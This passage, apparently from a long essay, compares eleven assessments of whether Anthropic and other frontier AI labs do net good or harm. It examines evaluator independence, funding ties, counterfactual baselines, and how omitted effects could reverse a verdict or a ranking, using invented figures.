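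Critics outside the movement reach a similar conclusion from very different beliefs. Bak-Coleman thinks people who claim that AI is about to destroy humanity are cranks, but he also doubts that the evaluators are independent. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, said in a published letter that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He replied that many of the forum's members grew with effective altruism money and share board members and advisers. Such ties are a good reason to check an evaluator's findings, but they don't show that any finding is wrong.

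A more specific accusation spread widely in September 2026. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR, so METR depends indirectly on the company it tests. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares didn't go to his organization. The couple no longer gains personally from the stake, but whichever charities the non-profit supports will still have more money if Anthropic does well. METR's rule against taking money from labs doesn't address such indirect dependence.

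A 2026 forum essay argues that donors have captured a group once it depends on them too heavily to publish results that threaten them, even if it has no such results at present. This test can identify the problem before anyone suppresses a finding. The essay compares the situation to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. A possible reply is that donors are simply funding work they believe in, and the author accepts that government money and other foundations could reduce the dependence.

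The essay also makes testable predictions. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years. Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than average, and METR should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. METR's $71 million in new commitments is some early evidence against the last prediction, but much weaker evidence if Bass is right about METR's funding sources.

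## Why do the lists differ, and when does a missing channel change the verdict?

The eleven lists may differ because the assessors had different decisions to make, had different evidence, and compared the labs with different hypothetical worlds. Financial ties may also play a part. For example, an assessor whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price may hesitate to criticise the company and may leave some of its harms off the list.

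### The decision each list served

Three of the documents are about whether to work at a lab: Carlsmith's post, the 80,000 Hours review and Remmelt's 2024 post. Their verdicts are very different, but they cover nearly the same channels. The review covers eleven, including all nine that Carlsmith weighs, and Remmelt's post includes eight of those nine, leaving out industry norms. Open Philanthropy, which was deciding on a grant, weighed only four of them.

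Critics' independence is the clearest sign that the effects a document counts depend on the decision it is about. All three documents about jobs cover it, but of the other eight, only Tallinn's comments do. Someone about to take a job has reason to ask how the salary and new colleagues will affect their judgement, and an investor like Tallinn has a similar reason. Someone writing about Anthropic from outside doesn't face that question.

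The decision also affects how much the rest of the list matters. In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says that an employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the employer is already doing, whether good or bad. A particular job can still have the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft helps however responsible the company is, but that the value of communications work depends on how responsible it is. Gaps in the company's list therefore matter much less to an applicant for a security job than to someone who would be promoting its products.

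A commenter on Remmelt's (2024) *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether it would be better if nobody at the three labs worked on safety, a different question from the one the post set out to answer. Remmelt replied that employees could help by narrowing what the systems are for, but that he would rather the labs didn't hire for nearly ceremonial safety roles. He added that he wasn't quite answering what a lab should do, because he cared about what individuals could do to keep things from getting worse. An executive dividing a budget would also need to know where the safety team's money would go if the team closed, which Remmelt's list doesn't cover.

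The decision is a much better predictor of which subjects come up than of what people say about them. Remmelt's 2024 post and Carlsmith agree on the direction of the effect for only four of the eight channels they share, and they directly contradict each other on safety research and policy influence.

### What the evidence allowed

Assessors don't seem to have listed mainly what they could document. Companies announce their funding rounds, but only five of the eleven documents weigh capital. Eight weigh public beliefs, though none includes a measurement of them.

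The availability of evidence explains individual gaps better. Nobody writing in 2025 could have counted the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. Other gaps exist because the information is secret, such as what Open Philanthropy gained from its board seat at OpenAI.

Insiders know more than outsiders, but 80,000 Hours warns job applicants that a company's staff are people who already believe in its decisions, even if most will speak honestly about its good effects. It recommends looking at costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals. This is sensible advice for judging a company's intentions, but the size of a safety expenditure doesn't show how much it reduces risk.

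Assessors sometimes leave out a consideration because the evidence is poor. 80,000 Hours says that replaceability, meaning how far someone else would have done the same work, is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. But leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero. If a new employee does 100 hours of harmful work and the next candidate would have done 90 of them, the employee adds 10 hours, but an estimate that ignores replaceability counts all 100. 80,000 Hours has another reason to accept that error, since common-sense morality tells people not to do harmful work even if someone else would do it anyway. That is a good reason to refuse a job, but it doesn't change the job's effect on the chance of catastrophe.

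### Compared with which world?

For a whole company, accounting for replaceability means choosing a baseline, which is what would have happened without the company. In August 2026 a forum commenter objected to the argument that Anthropic must have done net harm because it accelerated AI capabilities. The commenter wrote that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably still have been at the frontier, and OpenAI might have pulled ahead at using AI to improve AI.

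The commenter then asked whether labs in that world would work as closely with the British government's AI Security Institute, and whether researchers would have done as many experiments on models they deliberately train to misbehave. The commenter also asked whether AI safety groups would expect as much money, and whether any company would have given defenders a head start like the one with Mythos. The commenter was still uncertain whether Anthropic had done good on balance.

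Carlsmith makes a larger claim that relies on the same kind of baseline. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He also warns that people can abuse this reasoning when they just want to be part of the action.

The reply is that a defender of Anthropic has to show, not assume, that something would have replaced it. Other labs existed, but whether they would have moved as fast depends on where Anthropic's researchers, investors and customers would have gone, and how soon. In another forum discussion, one participant suggested that two later competitors, xAI and Inflection, started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. If so, a world without Anthropic might have had three fewer labs. Another participant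 thought ChatGPT would have drawn them into the race anyway, but was imagining a world where Anthropic turned down a partnership with Amazon, while the first was imagining one where Anthropic never existed.

The same applies to the benefits. If someone else would have scaled up the models, someone else might also have written a scaling policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's harmful work adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and its good work removes half a point, before allowing for what other companies would have done. If they would have done 90% of the harm anyway but only 20% of the good, Anthropic itself adds 0.2 points and removes 0.4, so it lowers the risk on balance. If they would have done only 75% of the harm, it adds 0.5 points and raises the risk on balance. None of the eleven documents gives a figure for how much of the harm or the good other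 companies would have done.

Some forum users have discussed removing a lab that already exists. One thought that extinction would not become less likely if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic, because OpenAI's leaders deserve less trust and the other competitors would keep racing. But the same user thought it would help if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took over both, because Alphabet has better security and less commercial need for urgent progress, and the race would lose two competitors. The user had come to see Anthropic's founding as a good choice and OpenAI's as a bad one.

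A critic answered that this assumes nobody will act after the takeover. Ending the race requires several companies to drop out, and each exit makes it easier to remove the rest. Another argument was that a lab with fewer rivals has more reason to spend on safety. Each of three equally matched labs has a one in three chance of winning, and each of two has a one in two chance, so a lab in a two-way race is 1.5 times as likely to benefit from its own safety spending. Two labs can also reach an agreement more easily than three. The original user replied that one giant company isn't easier to stop than two of half the size. Counting competitors therefore can't settle whether the world is safer without one of them.

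A much wider baseline is a world without any of the three labs. Remmelt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the LessWrong forum. Habryka thought that people and ideas from the AI safety community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world where none of them existed, though he was quite uncertain. Anthropic's supporters can't defend it against this baseline by comparing it with OpenAI, because OpenAI wouldn't exist either. Each lab could be better than its likely replacement even if the three together have made the world more dangerous.

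Critics also compare Anthropic with a better version of itself. One wrote that Anthropic's main contribution could have been ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, by informing governments and pressing for laws that stop the race. The August commenter conceded that Anthropic could have done better, but thought many of the attractive alternatives were never really available. Comparing Anthropic with an ideal version is useful to anyone who wants to change the company's conduct, but it doesn't establish whether the world is better off with the actual company than without it.

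The choice of baseline explains more about why the verdicts differ than about why the lists differ. Carlsmith and Remmelt both list acceleration as a harm of Anthropic, but Carlsmith gives it much less weight because his baseline already includes a race.

### Ties to the labs

People who had been hired by a lab or had funded it generally judged it more kindly than outsiders did. Ties to a lab may bias people in its favour, but people may also join and fund labs they already think are good. Eleven documents aren't enough to separate these explanations, especially since they were chosen partly for their authors' different positions. They also aren't enough to separate the effect of a tie from the decision to take a job or buy shares, because that decision creates the tie.

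Ties clearly don't prevent people from listing harms. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that its largest funder has a connection to Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nine of the eleven channels in its review still include a harm. Open Philanthropy disclosed its own ties to OpenAI's staff and listed far fewer harms. A tie could also make a listed harm seem smaller, which wouldn't show up in codes for direction.

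Comparing the same person's views before and after taking a job would be better evidence. Carlsmith published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can check what changes. Even this comparison lacks a neutral starting point, since he already held shares in public companies that gain from AI, and he showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to communications staff at Anthropic before publishing it. He intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and to see his equity lose value. One reader of the post thought it mattered more for him to refuse equity than for someone else to, because he may end up in a role where people need to see that he has few conflicts of interest.

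Jacob Hilton's later change of mind about OpenAI is hard to interpret too, because the company had changed in the meantime.

Money may also affect who asks whether a lab does more harm than good. Tallinn has noted that outside AI hardly anyone worries about this with a start-up. He thinks this is the main reason venture capitalists tend to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, and adds that people who are unsure whether their work helps or harms find it harder to raise money. If he is right, many of the people who decide which labs get funded never list a lab's effects on AI risk.

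### How large an omission has to be

The number of channels a list omits doesn't determine whether its verdict is right, since one omission can be enough to make it wrong. As an invented example, suppose an assessor lists four effects of a lab on the chance of catastrophe. Safety research lowers it by 0.6 percentage points, policy influence by 0.3 and industry norms by 0.2, while race pressure raises it by 0.7. The net effect is a reduction of 0.4 points, so the lab appears to make the world safer.

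Now suppose the assessor left out capital (+0.3) and diffusion (+0.2). The true total is +0.1, and the lab makes the world more dangerous. If the assessor also left out protective use (−0.2), the total is −0.1 and the original verdict was right. The omitted effects reverse this verdict if they sum to more than +0.4. More generally, the sign of a verdict is safe only if the omitted effects can't sum to more than the listed net in the opposite direction.

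Many small omissions can together reverse the verdict. An assessment that lists four of the thirteen channels leaves out nine. If each missing channel could add at most 0.04 points, the nine could add at most 0.36, which is too little to reverse the verdict, but at 0.05 points each they could add 0.45, which is enough.

An omitted channel may already be part of a listed one. Much of the harm from capital, for example, comes from buying chips that speed up research, so an assessor who has fully counted acceleration shouldn't add that harm again. An omitted channel can also change the size of a listed one. Safety research does less good if acceleration leaves no time to apply it, so an assessor who left out acceleration could put safety research at −0.6 when it should be −0.3. Correcting that error would shrink the listed total to −0.1, and any further harm above 0.1 points would reverse the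 verdict.

None of the eleven documents gives sizes for its channels, so nobody can apply the rule to them exactly, but a missing channel is clearly more likely to change some verdicts than others. Remmelt's 2025 verdict on Anthropic is the least likely to change, because it rests almost entirely on acceleration. Adding protective use to his list would hardly affect his verdict, but an error about acceleration would affect it a great deal. Carlsmith's verdict is more likely to change, because he is less sure of it and leaves out four channels. Three of them (diffusion, military use and capital) could count against Anthropic, and the fourth, protective use, might compensate.

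Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a special case because only the harm caused by the grant itself matters for the decision. Open Philanthropy left out acceleration, race pressure and the risk from OpenAI's own systems. The grant's contribution to these may be tiny, but Open Philanthropy also said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact. To be consistent, it has to count small chances of large harm too.

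### Why a ranking can survive when a verdict doesn't

A ranking depends on the differences between labs, so an omission that affects them all equally doesn't change it. The table uses invented numbers for three labs, again in percentage points.

| Lab | Listed effects | With +0.5 omitted for every lab | With +0.7 omitted for A and +0.1 for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
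| C | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

If the omitted harm is the same for A and B, A stays in first place but now raises the risk instead of lowering it. In the last column, B overtakes A because the omitted harm is 0.6 points larger for A, which is more than A's 0.5-point lead. Omitted effects therefore can't reverse the order of two labs unless they differ by more than the gap between the labs' scores.

A ranking is enough for someone who has decided to work at a lab and only needs to choose one. 80,000 Hours refers readers to AI Lab Watch for this choice, and reports that the site ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and then DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. But 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid jobs that mainly help a company succeed unless they trust the company to be a force for good, which a first-place ranking doesn't establish.

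The omitted effects probably differ in size between companies. For example, none of the three scorecards covers capital, and Anthropic's staff will probably give far more money to groups that watch AI companies than Google DeepMind's staff will. Those donations could help or hurt Anthropic's position. Nobody can say how large the difference would have to be to change the ranking, because the scorecards' grades can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

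### Adding dollars to months

Ledgers can have the same trouble with units. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Impact Assessment Model* measures the value of Anthropic's safety research in dollars a year and the company's contribution to the race in months of lost time, so subtracting one from the other requires deciding how much a month is worth. The page is an example of a ledger, but not a source of evidence about Anthropic, because its metadata include a summary labelled as a language model's, don't identify who or what wrote the rest, and list no sources.

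A later table on the page does assign a dollar cost to the months of acceleration, but doesn't explain how it was calculated. In the optimistic scenario, three months of acceleration cost $500 million, or about $167 million a month. The other entries, for research, policy and misuse, add up to a benefit of $450 million, so the total is −$50 million, although the page elsewhere calls this scenario "clearly positive". The total would be positive if a month cost less than $150 million. In the middle scenario, the other entries add up to zero, so the negative total comes entirely from the cost assigned to acceleration.

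The sum also mixes time periods. It counts the acceleration as an annual cost, but the page describes a single shift spread over several years. The total is incomplete too, because it has no figure for two channels that Longterm Wiki lists as effects, the concentration of talent and the investment that Anthropic attracts.

A better conversion would turn both entries into changes in the chance of catastrophe. To use two more invented numbers, if each month of acceleration adds 0.05 percentage points and each year of Anthropic's research removes 0.1, then six months of acceleration cancel three years of research. The estimates of how many weeks sooner general AI will arrive because of ChatGPT need the same conversion before anyone can compare them with a benefit. The value of a month depends on what people would do with it, so those who expect a pause to produce good safety research will value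 it much more than those who expect the time to be wasted.
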